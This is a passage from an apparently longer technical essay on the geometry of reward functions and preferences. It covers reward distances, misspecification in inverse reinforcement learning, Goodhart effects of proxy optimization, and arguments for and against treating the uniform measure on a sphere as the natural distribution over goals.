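The theory has been used more in proofs. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how an agent's behaviour depends on its reward function. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent picks better actions more often and a temperature parameter sets how random its choices are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if this assumption is true, unlimited data determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, so the learned reward is at STARC distance zero from the true one. Assuming the wrong temperature does no harm, but no other error in the assumption is safe for every reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the same standard distance to study how far the learned reward can be from the true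 one when the assumption is wrong.

The guarantee disappears if someone uses the learned reward in a different environment. Suppose the discount factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂. A shaping term for γ₁ equals a shaping term for γ₂ plus a leftover reward:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s').

The leftover gives the agent a new reason to seek or avoid certain states. If the discount factor changes by 0.001, the leftover is small for ordinary potentials, but a potential Φ in the millions makes it dominate the original reward, and the potential −Φ produces the opposite goal. All of these functions fit the data equally well, so the candidates can be up to 1 apart in the new setting, the maximum distance under the standard metric. This holds for any change in the discount factor, however small, as long as actions affect what happens next. It also holds for any change in the transition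 probabilities, even in a single state, because S'-redistribution can be just as extreme. These results describe the worst candidate that fits the data, and a learning program that favours rewards of moderate size may never choose it.

### Optimizing an imperfect reward

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize it. In the polytope, this happens at the boundary. An agent optimizing a proxy reward can at first move straight along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true return if the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away. When the agent reaches a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true return while still raising the proxy's.

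An upper limit on the angle between the two arrows therefore gives a stopping rule. If they are at most 30 degrees apart, any movement within 60 degrees of the proxy's arrow is within 90 degrees of the true one, so it cannot lower the true return. The agent can safely continue until its next step would be more than 60 degrees from the proxy's arrow. Using this rule requires a limit on how wrong the proxy might be, which can be stated as a STARC distance.

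### Far apart but equally good to optimize

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. In the two-state world, (0, −1, −0.01, 0) and (0, −0.01, −1, 0) have the same best policy, staying put, so a perfect optimizer would lose nothing by using the wrong one. But their distance is 0.40 under the standard metric, and W is about 0.74, because they rank the other policies very differently. Completeness guarantees that distant rewards rank some pair of policies differently, but no competent agent may ever need to choose between those two.

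This may be why distance can be a poor guide to performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods that repeatedly revise a reward function to improve training. On simulated robot tasks, it measures the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's own reward. Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's, and closeness did not predict the benchmark score. The rank correlations were −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, although they reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. The distances covered only transitions that a competent policy makes, so they could have missed differences elsewhere.

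## The uniform measure on a sphere and what it says about random goals

The uniform measure is the obvious way to measure how common a kind of goal is on the sphere. It gives each region a share proportional to its size. Filling a table of rewards with independent Gaussian random numbers amounts to choosing this measure.

### The only measure that rotations leave unchanged

Let d be the dimension of the space that contains the sphere. For utilities over m outcomes, d is m − 1. For reward functions treated as equivalent when they order policies the same way, d is |S|(|A| − 1). A rotation here is any linear map that preserves the inner product, and therefore lengths and angles, so reflections are included. The uniform measure is the only probability measure on the sphere that gives every region the same probability as each of its rotated copies. Which maps are rotations depends on the inner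 product, so the uniform measure does too.

A circle has only one probability measure that rotations leave unchanged. If we cut the circle into n equal arcs, any arc can be rotated onto any other, so each must have measure 1/n. This holds for every n, so the measure of any arc is its length divided by the circumference.

In higher dimensions, we can use a random rotation to show that the sphere has only one rotation-invariant probability measure. Suppose we draw a point from any such measure and apply a random rotation, chosen so that no rotation is favoured over another. The rotated point still follows the original measure. But its distribution is the same wherever the point started, because a fixed rotation can carry any starting point to any other, and combining a fixed rotation with a random one leaves it just as random. Every rotation-invariant measure must therefore equal this one distribution.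 Mukherjee (2017), in *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem*, quotes this uniqueness result as a simple version of Haar's theorem. Durand and colleagues add a condition that doesn't mention rotations, which is that a measure giving the same share to all balls of equal radius must be the uniform one.

Relabelling the outcomes rotates the sphere, so the uniform measure gives every strict ranking the same probability, and it gives ties probability zero. Durand and colleagues therefore offer it as an extension of the Impartial Culture, a standard model in voting theory in which each voter is equally likely to have any strict ranking. Total indifference is not on the sphere, so including it requires assigning it a probability separately.

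For three outcomes, reversing all preferences is also a rotation, so exactly half of all goals rank a fair coin toss between the best and worst outcomes above the middle one. That is the same share as when we drew utilities uniformly between 0 and 1, but the shares differ for stronger preferences for the gamble. The middle outcome is less than a quarter of the way from worst to best for 23% of goals on the circle, compared with 25% for uniform draws and 40% for exponential draws.

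### Drawing a random goal

One way to draw a goal from the uniform measure is to take m independent values from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then center and scale them. For example, draws of 0.3, −1.2 and 1.5 have a mean of 0.2. Centering them gives (0.1, −1.4, 1.3), and scaling then gives (0.05, −0.73, 0.68).

This works because of the shape of the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying the densities of m independent values gives

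exp(−(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_m²)/2),

up to a constant. This depends only on the vector's length, so every direction is equally likely. Centering projects the vector at right angles onto the space of vectors that sum to zero, where it is again Gaussian with no preferred direction. Dividing by the length keeps this symmetry, and only the uniform measure has it. For reward functions we draw one value per transition, then project away shaping and S'-redistribution instead of the mean.

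Drawing coordinates independently from other distributions usually favours some directions. For example, if we draw each of d coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1, the vectors fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards the middles of its faces. After we scale the vectors onto the sphere, the density towards a corner is d^(d/2) times the density towards the middle of a face. This ratio is 2 for a square and 100,000 for a ten-dimensional cube.

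### The Herschel–Maxwell theorem

The Gaussian is the only distribution that has both independent coordinates and rotation invariance. The astronomer John Herschel argued this in 1850 for measurement errors, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued it in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules. *Maxwell and the normal distribution* (2017) notes that both men assumed these two properties, Herschel in two dimensions and Maxwell in three. Several historians suspect that Maxwell adapted Herschel's derivation.

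By the theorem, if a vector's coordinates are independent and its distribution is unchanged by rotation, the coordinates are normal with mean 0 and equal variance. Suppose each coordinate has a density f. Independence makes the joint density of two coordinates f(x)·f(y), and rotation invariance makes this depend only on x² + y². Its logarithm, log f(x) + log f(y), therefore also depends only on x² + y². This is possible only if log f(x) has the form a − c·x², so f is a Gaussian density.

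Mukherjee gives a proof that uses the sphere and doesn't assume a density. The proof extends the symmetry from two independent coordinates to any number n. Dividing either such a vector or a Gaussian vector by its length gives a uniform point on the sphere, so the first coordinates of the two scaled vectors have the same distribution. As n grows, the length of each vector divided by √n converges to a constant, by the law of large numbers. The first coordinate of the original vector must therefore be Gaussian, up to a constant factor.

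The theorem concerns the vector before scaling. In the plane, a vector with independent coordinates can have an exactly uniform direction even if the coordinates are not Gaussian, for example when each has density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴). With three or more independent coordinates, a uniform direction implies that the coordinates are Gaussian.

Sampling a reward table with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and equal variance produces the uniform measure, even if the researcher chose Gaussians only because they were the software's default. Conversely, a researcher who wants independent entries and no favoured direction has to use Gaussians, though this doesn't settle whether anyone should want both properties.

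### Why two random goals are nearly perpendicular

Let t be the cosine of the angle between a fixed goal and a random one. If we rotate the sphere so that the fixed goal points along the first axis, t is the first coordinate of the random goal. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and all coordinates have the same distribution, so t² averages 1/d. The typical size of t is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.71 for d = 2 and 0.1 for d = 100.

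For the exact distribution, consider all the goals at an angle θ from the fixed one. They form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, like a circle of latitude on a globe, and its size is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). This is the density of the angle that Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive, up to a constant. Switching from θ to t = cos θ divides it by sin θ, so the density of the cosine is proportional to

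(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1.

For d = 2 this is highest near −1 and 1. For d = 3 it is flat, and for larger d it has a peak at 0 that gets narrower as d grows. Integrating it gives the share of goals in any range of angles:

| d | Cosine above 0.5 (within 60°) | Between 80° and 100° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 5 in 100 million | 92% |

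We can check the first two rows by hand. On a circle, the goals within 60° of a given goal take up 120 of 360 degrees. For d = 3, the cosine is uniform between −1 and 1, and a quarter of that range lies above 0.5. In every row, the share with cosine below −0.5 equals the share above 0.5, so a random goal is as likely to be nearly opposite to a given one as to be similar to it.

For large d, the deviation from a right angle is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians, or about 57/√d degrees. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) credits this observation to Émile Borel. In the example with 32 states and 4 actions, d is 96, so the standard deviation is about 6 degrees, and roughly 9 goals in 100 million lie within 60 degrees of a given goal. If equivalent reward functions differ only by shaping and scale, d is 4064 and the standard deviation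 is 0.9 degrees.

Cai and colleagues also show that the angle between two random goals differs from 90° by ε or more with probability at most a constant times √d·(cos ε)^(d−2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the number of goals grows more slowly than exponentially in d, even the pair furthest from perpendicular is therefore nearly at a right angle when d is large. A thousand random goals with d = 100 form 499,500 pairs, and the chance that any pair is less than 60° apart is below 3%.

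They describe their results as a precise version of the folklore that random vectors in high dimension are almost always nearly perpendicular. This is true only for some ways of drawing the vectors. Two high-dimensional vectors whose entries are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 meet at an angle of about 41 degrees (a cosine near 0.75), because their entries are all positive. This gives the vectors a shared component, which centering removes.

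Goals that have something in common can also be much closer together. Durand and colleagues model a polarized population with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density relative to the uniform measure is proportional to exp(κt), where t is the cosine of the angle to a central goal and κ sets the concentration. With d = 100 and κ = 100, a typical member is about 51 degrees from the centre, and two typical members are about 67 degrees apart. High dimension alone therefore does not make goals nearly perpendicular, but it does when they are drawn independently from the uniform measure.

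The Pearson distance is √((1 − t)/2), so a right angle gives 0.707 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.5. For d = 100, about 95% of random goals are between 0.63 and 0.77 away from a given one. A learned reward at distance 0.5 from the true one is therefore far closer than a random goal would typically be, but that is a low standard. In the EPIC maze experiment, one of the adversarially learned rewards was at distance 0.572 under random coverage, an angle of about 70 degrees, and the policy trained on it did very badly.

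### The share of goals for which a policy is best

The same measure gives the share of goals for which a given policy is optimal. For lotteries over m outcomes, each outcome is best for 1/m of all goals, by symmetry. With three outcomes, the goals for which C is best therefore take up 120 degrees of the circle.

For policies, we need the polytope of occupancy measures. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. One part of the proof shows that every corner comes from a deterministic policy. Each corner is the unique optimum for some reward function, and every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so that policy's occupancy measure must be the corner.

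A policy with occupancy measure x is optimal for a reward function R exactly when R · (x − y) ≥ 0 for every other point y of the polytope. These reward functions form the normal cone at x (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*). A cone from the centre of a sphere cuts out a piece of its surface, and the size of that piece is the cone's solid angle. As a fraction of the whole sphere, the solid angle is the share of goals for which the policy is optimal. The cones at the polytope's corners cover the sphere and overlap only where policies tie, so their shares add up to 1. A policy that is optimal only in ties has a share of zero.

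In the two-state world the polytope is a kite, so each cone is an ordinary angle. Its edges are perpendicular to the two sides that meet at the corner, which makes it 180 degrees minus the corner's own angle. With equal weight on all four moves, and angles measured in the space of all four frequencies, the shares are:

| Policy | Angle at the corner | Angle of the cone | Share of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
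| Always stay put | 131.8° | 48.2° | 13.4% |
| Go to 2 and remain there | 77.4° | 102.6° | 28.5% |
| Go to 1 and remain there | 77.4° | 102.6° | 28.5% |
| Always switch | 73.4° | 106.6° | 29.6% |

Sharper corners have wider cones. Staying put has the smallest share because it is best only if neither state is much better to stay in than the other. Otherwise the agent should leave the worse state.

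In inverse reinforcement learning, these shares measure how much an observation narrows down the goal. Seeing an optimal agent stay put in both states rules out about 87% of goals, and seeing it switch rules out about 70%. Kim and colleagues extend the idea to imperfect demonstrators, allowing each to fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. Each demonstrator then gives a set of possible rewards, and adding demonstrators can shrink the overlap of these sets but not enlarge it. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so a uniform draw from their set would give different shares from a uniform draw on the sphere.

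Larger polytopes have too many corners to list in a table. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are up to 4³², or about 2 × 10¹⁹, deterministic policies, so the average cone holds a tiny share of the goals. To check whether most goals favour some behaviour, we have to add up the shares held by the cones of all the policies that show it. In practice, we can estimate this total by drawing Gaussian rewards, solving for the best policy each time, and counting how often that policy shows the behaviour.

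### What a right angle does and does not mean

By the soundness theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a small angle between two goals limits how much an agent can lose under one goal by following the other. Random goals in high dimension are almost never at a small angle, so this limit almost never applies to them.

But perpendicular goals are unrelated rather than opposed. Suppose we pick two lotteries so that the direction from one to the other is uniformly random. Two goals at an angle θ disagree about which lottery is better with probability θ/180°. Goals 60° apart therefore disagree a third of the time, perpendicular goals half the time, and opposite goals always. If an agent uses a random goal to pick the best of 101 outcomes, its choice is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking of a second, independently drawn goal, just as if the agent had picked blindly.

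Whether perpendicular goals conflict depends on the options. Suppose Eve cares only about whether the walls are blue or red and prefers blue, while Finn cares only about whether dinner is soup or pasta and prefers soup. Their centered utilities over the four combinations are perpendicular. If all four are available, blue walls with soup is ideal for both. If only blue walls with pasta and red walls with soup are available, they want opposite things. Even with all four available, an agent acting only for Finn doesn't care about the walls and may well paint them red.

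Goals more than 90 degrees apart can share an optimal policy, because some cones are wider than a right angle. In the two-state world, always switching is optimal under both (0, 2, −0.9, 0) and (0, −0.9, 2, 0), whose shortest representatives are 99 degrees apart.

When the angle between a proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy usually raises the true return at first, but the gain may not last. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested proxies at a range of angles, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the polytope as well as the angle.

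## The argument that the uniform measure is the natural one

The shares and angles in the previous section depend on measuring area with the dot product. Durand and colleagues give the most developed argument for measuring it that way. They derive the round sphere from assumptions that don't refer to rotations, then take the uniform measure from that sphere.

### The problem from voting theory

Under the Impartial Culture, each of the 24 strict rankings of four candidates has probability 1/24, independently for each voter. In approval voting and range voting, however, ballots depend on more than the voter's ranking, and voters who don't know how others will vote also have to compare lotteries over possible winners. To extend the Impartial Culture to such voters, we also need to know how they are distributed within each ranking, and treating all candidates alike does not determine that distribution.

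Durand and colleagues therefore look for a distance between preferences first. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The space of equivalence classes, without total indifference, has a Riemannian metric.
2. For any two classes that are not opposites, the preferences that respect everything the two agree on form a segment of a geodesic.
3. Relabelling the outcomes leaves every distance unchanged.

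If there are at least four outcomes, it follows that the metric is the round one, up to a constant factor.

A Riemannian metric assigns an inner product to each point of a space, and this inner product varies smoothly from point to point. It gives the length of any small step from that point. Adding up the lengths of the steps along a path gives the path's length, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. A geodesic is a path that is shortest between any two nearby points on it, such as the equator on a globe.

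### How the proof works

On the sphere, the preferences that respect everything two people agree on form an arc of a great circle, unless the two people have opposite preferences. Under the second premise, therefore, the geodesics of the unknown metric are the great circles, although the metric may assign them different lengths.

We can project half of the sphere from its centre onto a flat sheet. Each great circle lies in a plane through the centre, and this plane meets the sheet in a straight line, so every geodesic of the unknown metric is straight on the sheet.

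The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami asked in 1865 which surfaces allow a map of this kind. His interest came from geography, according to *On Hilbert's fourth problem* (Papadopoulos, 2013). Earlier mapmakers had mostly tried to preserve angles or areas, but Beltrami wanted maps that show shortest routes as straight lines. He proved that only surfaces of constant curvature have such maps. Curvature measures how small triangles differ from flat ones, whose angles add up to 180 degrees. The angles add up to more than that on a globe and less on a saddle. *Beltrami's theorem via parabolic geometry* (Eastwood, 2017) includes the converse, stating that a surface has constant curvature exactly when such a map exists around every point.

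With four outcomes the space of preferences is two-dimensional, the case Beltrami solved. *Projectively invariant objects and the index of the group of affine transformations* (2016) credits the extension to higher dimensions to Schur in 1886. The higher-dimensional proof in *Funk and Hilbert geometries from the Finslerian Viewpoint* (2013) first shows that the curvature at a point is the same in every two-dimensional direction, then uses a lemma of Schur's to show that it is the same at every point. On a surface there is only one such direction at each point, so the lemma does not apply and the proof needs a separate calculation.

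A space shaped like a sphere cannot have zero or negative constant curvature, so the curvature here is positive. After rescaling, a distance-preserving map takes the space onto the ordinary unit sphere. This map takes geodesics to geodesics, and Durand and colleagues show that any such map comes from a linear map of the centered utilities. The unknown metric is therefore the round metric of some inner product. This inner product need not be the dot product, because every inner product satisfies the first two premises.

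The dot product is the only neutral inner product on centered utilities, up to scale. Take four agents, each of whom cares about getting a different one of the four outcomes and is indifferent among the other three. Their centered utilities are (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4) and its rearrangements. Relabelling the outcomes can turn any of these vectors into any other, and any pair into any other pair, so under a neutral inner product all four have the same squared length ℓ and every pair has the same inner product c. The four vectors add up to zero, and taking the inner product of the first vector with this sum gives ℓ + 3c = 0, so c = −ℓ/3. Every centered utility is a combination of these four vectors, so ℓ determines the whole inner product and changing ℓ only rescales it. The dot product is the case ℓ = 3/4, c = −1/4.

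### From a metric to a measure

A Riemannian metric also defines area, or volume in higher dimensions. The sphere's total area is finite, so dividing each region's area by the total gives a probability measure, which is the uniform measure. The constant factor that the theorem leaves open cancels in the division.

With four outcomes, neutrality gives only 24 symmetries, one for each way of relabelling the outcomes, yet the resulting measure is unchanged by every rotation. This is an advantage over Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument that Euclidean distance treats all directions equally, because that argument assumes rotational symmetry from the start.

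But none of the three premises is about probability. If we draw four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then center and scale them, the resulting population is symmetric across outcomes and lies on the same round sphere, but isn't spread evenly over it. Under the uniform measure on the sphere, 15.4% of agents prefer their second-best outcome for certain to a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. The share is 19% with independent uniform utilities and 8.6% with independent exponential ones. To get 15.4%, we need a fourth assumption, that regions of equal area contain equal shares of the population.

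Durand and colleagues want such a measure because each single class usually has probability zero, so we have to compare the neighbourhoods around two preferences to say that one is more common than the other. The comparison is fair only if the neighbourhoods are the same size, which we need a metric to determine. This argument makes the uniform measure a good standard to measure populations against, but gives no reason to expect that any population follows it.

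### Three outcomes

The theorem is false when there are only three outcomes. The space is then a circle, and the only routes between two points are the two arcs joining them. These arcs are geodesics no matter how we assign lengths to the parts of the circle, so the second premise doesn't rule out any assignment.

Neutrality requires all six arcs to have the same length, because relabelling the outcomes carries the arc for any strict ranking onto the arc for any other. But it doesn't determine how length is distributed within an arc, so we can choose any distribution for one arc and copy it to the other five. Durand and colleagues' counterexample uses the edges of the cube, with distance along an edge proportional to the change in the middle utility. This metric satisfies all three premises but differs from the round metric.

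The difference shows up in how many agents are cautious. The table gives the share who prefer the middle outcome for certain to a high chance of the best one, with the worst one otherwise:

| How the utilities are drawn | Probability of each ranking | Prefer the middle to a 90% chance | Prefer the middle to a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly on the circle | 1/6 | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| Independently, uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/6 | 10% | 1% |
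| Independently, exponential | 1/6 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Independently, negative exponential | 1/6 | 18.2% | 2% |

In the third column, the middle outcome has to lie more than nine tenths of the way from worst to best. On the circle, that point is 24.8 degrees from the middle of a 60-degree arc, which leaves 5.2 degrees, or 8.7% of the arc. When utilities are drawn from an exponential distribution, the gap between the lowest and middle draws is on average half the gap between the middle and highest. The lower gap is more than nine times the upper one with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. Uniform draws give the same measure as length along the cube's edges.

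All four methods extend the Impartial Culture. Someone could exclude the two exponential methods by also requiring that reversing everyone's preferences changes nothing. The circle and the cube's edges both meet that requirement, so choosing between 8.7% and 10% would need another principle.

### Why a Riemannian metric?

Durand and colleagues say little in defence of their first premise, except that a Riemannian metric is natural to want on a smooth space. The premise excludes many other metrics. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for all the geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths. Beltrami's theorem answers this for Riemannian metrics, but Herbert Busemann, who worked on the problem for decades, remarked that Hilbert had evidently not been aware of "the immense number of these metrics".

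Papadopoulos describes a method that Busemann presented in 1966 for constructing such distances. The method puts a measure on the set of hyperplanes, the flat slices that divide a space in two, and defines the distance between two points as the measure of the hyperplanes that separate them. For preferences, each hyperplane through the origin contains the agents who are indifferent about one particular change of lottery, and agents on opposite sides disagree about whether the change is an improvement. The distance between two agents is therefore how often they disagree about comparisons between lotteries drawn from some chosen distribution. A path that preserves every agreement never crosses a hyperplane unnecessarily, so it is a shortest path, as the second premise requires.

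One obvious choice is to draw both lotteries independently and uniformly from all lotteries. This treats the outcomes alike, so it satisfies neutrality as well. With four outcomes, an agent who cares only about getting A and one who wants either A or B disagree on 30% of the comparisons. On the round sphere they are 54.7 degrees apart, which corresponds to disagreeing on 30.4%. The new distance therefore differs from the round one, and by the theorem it cannot be Riemannian.

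The two distances nearly agree in this example, but they can differ for other choices of comparisons. If nearly all the comparisons are between lotteries that almost guarantee a single outcome, the distance between two agents depends mostly on how many pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite order. Agents with the same ranking are then close together even if one avoids risk and the other seeks it.

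The round metric depends on a choice of distribution over comparisons, just as these rivals do, so a defender cannot reject them for needing one. It assumes that the direction of change from one lottery to the other is uniformly random, and drawing the lotteries themselves uniformly seems no less natural. A better defence is that a Riemannian metric gives a single definition of angle and area, whereas without an inner product at each point there are several competing definitions of area. This is a good reason to use a Riemannian metric if we need areas, but it is a reason of convenience and does not show that differences between preferences actually have this structure.

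### Why should shortest paths preserve agreement?

Durand and colleagues motivate their second premise with a story in which Betty convinces Alice to adopt her preferences. Alice's utilities change continuously until they match Betty's. They suggest that unless Betty argues in a "quite convoluted way", Alice takes a shortest path and keeps every preference the two shared at the start.

Durand's doctoral thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (2015), contains a longer version of the work, with a numerical example. A voter with utilities (−10, 0, 1, 2) is gradually persuaded by one with utilities (10, 0, 1, 2). They disagree only about the first candidate, so they rank any two lotteries the same way if both give this candidate the same chance of winning. Along the shortest path, the first voter's opinion of the first candidate improves, and the two voters continue to agree on all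 such pairs of lotteries.

Real persuasion often goes differently, because people can agree for different reasons. Suppose Alice and Betty both prefer cycling to work over driving, Alice because it is cheap and Betty because it is healthy. If Betty first convinces Alice that money doesn't matter and only later that health does, Alice may prefer driving in the meantime. Durand accepts that such detours happen in real life, but replies that we can reasonably decline to call them shortest paths.

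This answer is fair, but the premise is then about when one preference lies between two others and no longer depends on how people change their minds. The proposal is that a preference lies between two others if it respects everything they agree on. A distance that ignored this would have odd consequences, as we can see by measuring distance along the surface of the cube for four outcomes, where each agent's lowest utility is −1 and highest is 1.

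Let one agent have utilities (−1, 1, 0, 0) for A, B, C and D, and another (−1, 0, 1, 0). Both are indifferent between D for certain and an equal chance of A, B or C, because each option has expected utility 0. The point halfway along the shortest path over the surface is (−1, 1, 1, 0). An agent with these utilities values the lottery at 1/3 and D at 0, so it strictly prefers the lottery, even though the first two agents are indifferent. The midpoint that preserves their shared indifference is (−1, 1, 1, 1/3). Giving every agent the same lowest and highest utilities is a common way to normalize, but with four or more outcomes the second premise gives a reason not to measure distances that way. Of the three premises, the second has the best claim to follow from the nature of preferences.

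### When are outcomes symmetric?

Neutrality is easy to defend for elections, because a voting rule should not favour a candidate for their place on the ballot, and its designers don't know who will stand. Durand and colleagues contrast this with outcomes that have a structure before anyone forms preferences about them. Sums of money are the clearest example. Relabelling $10 as $1000 matters because almost everyone prefers more money to less. Candidates on a political spectrum are another example, since voters who like one candidate tend to like that candidate's neighbours.

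A list of outcomes may also lack symmetry because someone drew it up for convenience. If the outcomes are "dry" and "rain", dry weather is best for half of all agents. Splitting rain into morning rain and afternoon rain reduces this share to a third, although nothing about the weather has changed.

An extension in Durand's thesis, which Durand and colleagues had announced in 2014, shows how much depends on full symmetry. Suppose each voter can imagine a borderline candidate, one she would hesitate either to approve or to disapprove. We give this candidate utility 0, so that positive utilities mean approval. The real candidates are still interchangeable with one another, but not with the borderline one.

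Durand proves that for three or more real candidates the same premises now allow a family of metrics, each with its own uniform measure. The metrics differ in a free parameter ρ, which sets how much voters differ in their overall approval of the candidates relative to how much they differ about which candidates are better. With three candidates, the share of voters who approve of all three is 12.5% for ρ = 1 and 25% for ρ = 2, and it approaches 50% as ρ grows. Treating the borderline candidate as a fourth ordinary one, who then comes last for a quarter of voters, gives ρ = 2. Durand uses ρ = 1 in his simulations as a compromise between the extremes. So if even one outcome has a special role, the theorem no longer gives a unique metric. Many problems outside voting have such an outcome, for example the status quo or the agent's own destruction.

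### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is. For a die, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. One could argue in the same way that, if we know nothing about a population's goals, we should assume the highest-entropy distribution on the sphere, which is the uniform measure.

The analogy breaks down because a die has a finite number of faces, which we can count. On a continuous space we first have to choose a reference measure μ. If f is a distribution's density relative to μ, its entropy is

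−∫ f log f dμ.

With no other constraints, the entropy is largest when f equals 1 everywhere, so the resulting distribution is whatever measure μ we started from. For three outcomes, the share of agents who prefer the middle outcome to a 90% chance of the best is 8.7% if we start from length on the circle and 10% if we start from length along the cube's edges. Maximum entropy therefore can't independently support the uniform measure.

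Once they have the uniform measure, Durand and colleagues use entropy for a more modest purpose, to justify describing polarized populations with von Mises–Fisher distributions, which cluster around a central goal, the pole. When the concentration is zero, such a distribution is the uniform measure. Among all distributions on the sphere with a given average vector, the von Mises–Fisher distribution has the highest entropy, just as the Gaussian does in flat space for a given mean and standard deviation. Durand and colleagues conclude that it is the natural choice when we know nothing else. This follows if we accept the uniform measure as the reference, but a different reference would lead to a different family.

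They compare the von Mises–Fisher distribution with the Mallows model, a standard way to describe polarized rankings. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from a central ranking, usually measured as the number of pairs of candidates ranked in a different order. If the central ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, then the rankings 1, 4, 2, 3 and 4, 1, 3, 2 are equally likely because each is one swap away. In a von Mises–Fisher population, they can have different probabilities. If the pole represents a voter who strongly prefers candidate 1 to candidate 4 but barely prefers 3 to 2, more of the population swaps the last two candidates than the first two.

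### The Jeffreys prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over a model's unknown parameters before any data come in. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for deriving a prior from the model itself. The rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change when the parameters change slightly. *Statistical Analysis for Competing Risks' Model with Two Dependent Failure Modes* defines the prior's density for several parameters as proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. With one parameter, the density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

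The rule is attractive because its result does not depend on how we describe the parameters. If one statistician describes the goals by angles and another describes the same goals by fractions, they get the same prior, so the rule seems to solve the problem of choosing between the circle and the cube.

Suppose we observe noisy signals of an agent's goal that follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the true goal with known concentration κ. For three outcomes, the goal is an angle θ and each signal is an angle x with density proportional to exp(κ cos(x − θ)). The derivative of the log density with respect to θ is κ sin(x − θ), and the Fisher information is the average of its square. The distribution of x − θ is the same for every θ, so the information is constant and the Jeffreys prior is uniform on the circle. The same reasoning works on spheres of any dimension.

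The argument is circular, because anyone who uses this model has already accepted the round metric. The information is constant because the model spreads its errors by the same angle around every goal. *Progressive von Mises–Fisher Filtering Using Isotropic Sample Sets for Nonlinear Hyperspherical Estimation* describes the distribution as equally dispersed in all directions and based on arc length. *Approximation of Densities on Riemannian Manifolds* explains that statisticians expect distributions on a sphere to have the sphere's rotational symmetry.

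The Jeffreys prior depends on how the data are modeled. Let t again be the utility of the middle outcome, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. If an agent reports t with a normal error of fixed variance, the Fisher information is the same for every t, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform in t. Under this prior, 10% of agents prefer the middle outcome to a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst.

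Suppose instead that we offer an agent a choice between the middle outcome and a lottery whose chance of the best outcome we draw uniformly at random, and record only which she takes. She takes the middle outcome with probability t. The Fisher information is then 1/(t(1 − t)), so the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and the share rises to 20.5%. The Jeffreys rule therefore gives three different results for three ways of gathering data, and each comes from the model of the errors.

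Some writers treat the uniform distribution on a sphere as the obvious default. *Deep generative model embedding of single-cell RNA-Seq profiles on hyperspheres*, for example, calls it "a natural prior" in a method that represents biological cells as points on a sphere. That is reasonable when a method's designers chose the sphere and its distances. For preferences, however, the choice of distance needs justification, which neither entropy nor the Jeffreys rule provides.

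### A reference, not a model of real preferences

Durand and colleagues want a neutral standard for comparison. They do not aim to find a measure that represents real preferences, which they say would take observation and experiments. If a survey finds a larger share of voters in some region of the sphere than the uniform measure assigns to it, this suggests a trend in the population that a researcher could try to explain.

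They also say the round sphere may not be the best representation for a particular problem. Their guiding principle is to add as little information as possible, so a researcher who has information, such as the candidates' positions on a political spectrum, should use it.

Durand's thesis follows this advice. It studies how often a group of voters could vote insincerely to elect a candidate they all prefer. Durand simulates elections with voters drawn uniformly from the sphere, then with polarized populations and with candidates on a political spectrum, and finally uses data from real elections.

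## How the uniform measure depends on the choice of inner product

Each inner product defines its own sphere and its own uniform measure. Neutrality singles out the dot product when there are at least four outcomes and all are interchangeable, but in many spaces of goals the outcomes aren't interchangeable. In those spaces, two people who sample goals "uniformly" under different inner products can disagree about what most goals are like, even in a world with two states.

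### No measure is right for every inner product

An invertible linear map A sends the direction of a vector x to the direction of Ax. No probability measure on directions stays the same under all such maps when d, the dimension of the space containing the sphere, is at least 2. If one did, the choice of inner product would not matter, because for any two inner products, some invertible linear map turns one into the other.

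Suppose a probability measure were invariant under every invertible linear map. Rotations are such maps, so it would have to be the uniform measure. According to *Rotation equivalence and cocycle superrigidity* (2022), invariance under a countable group of rotations is enough if its members come arbitrarily close to every rotation.

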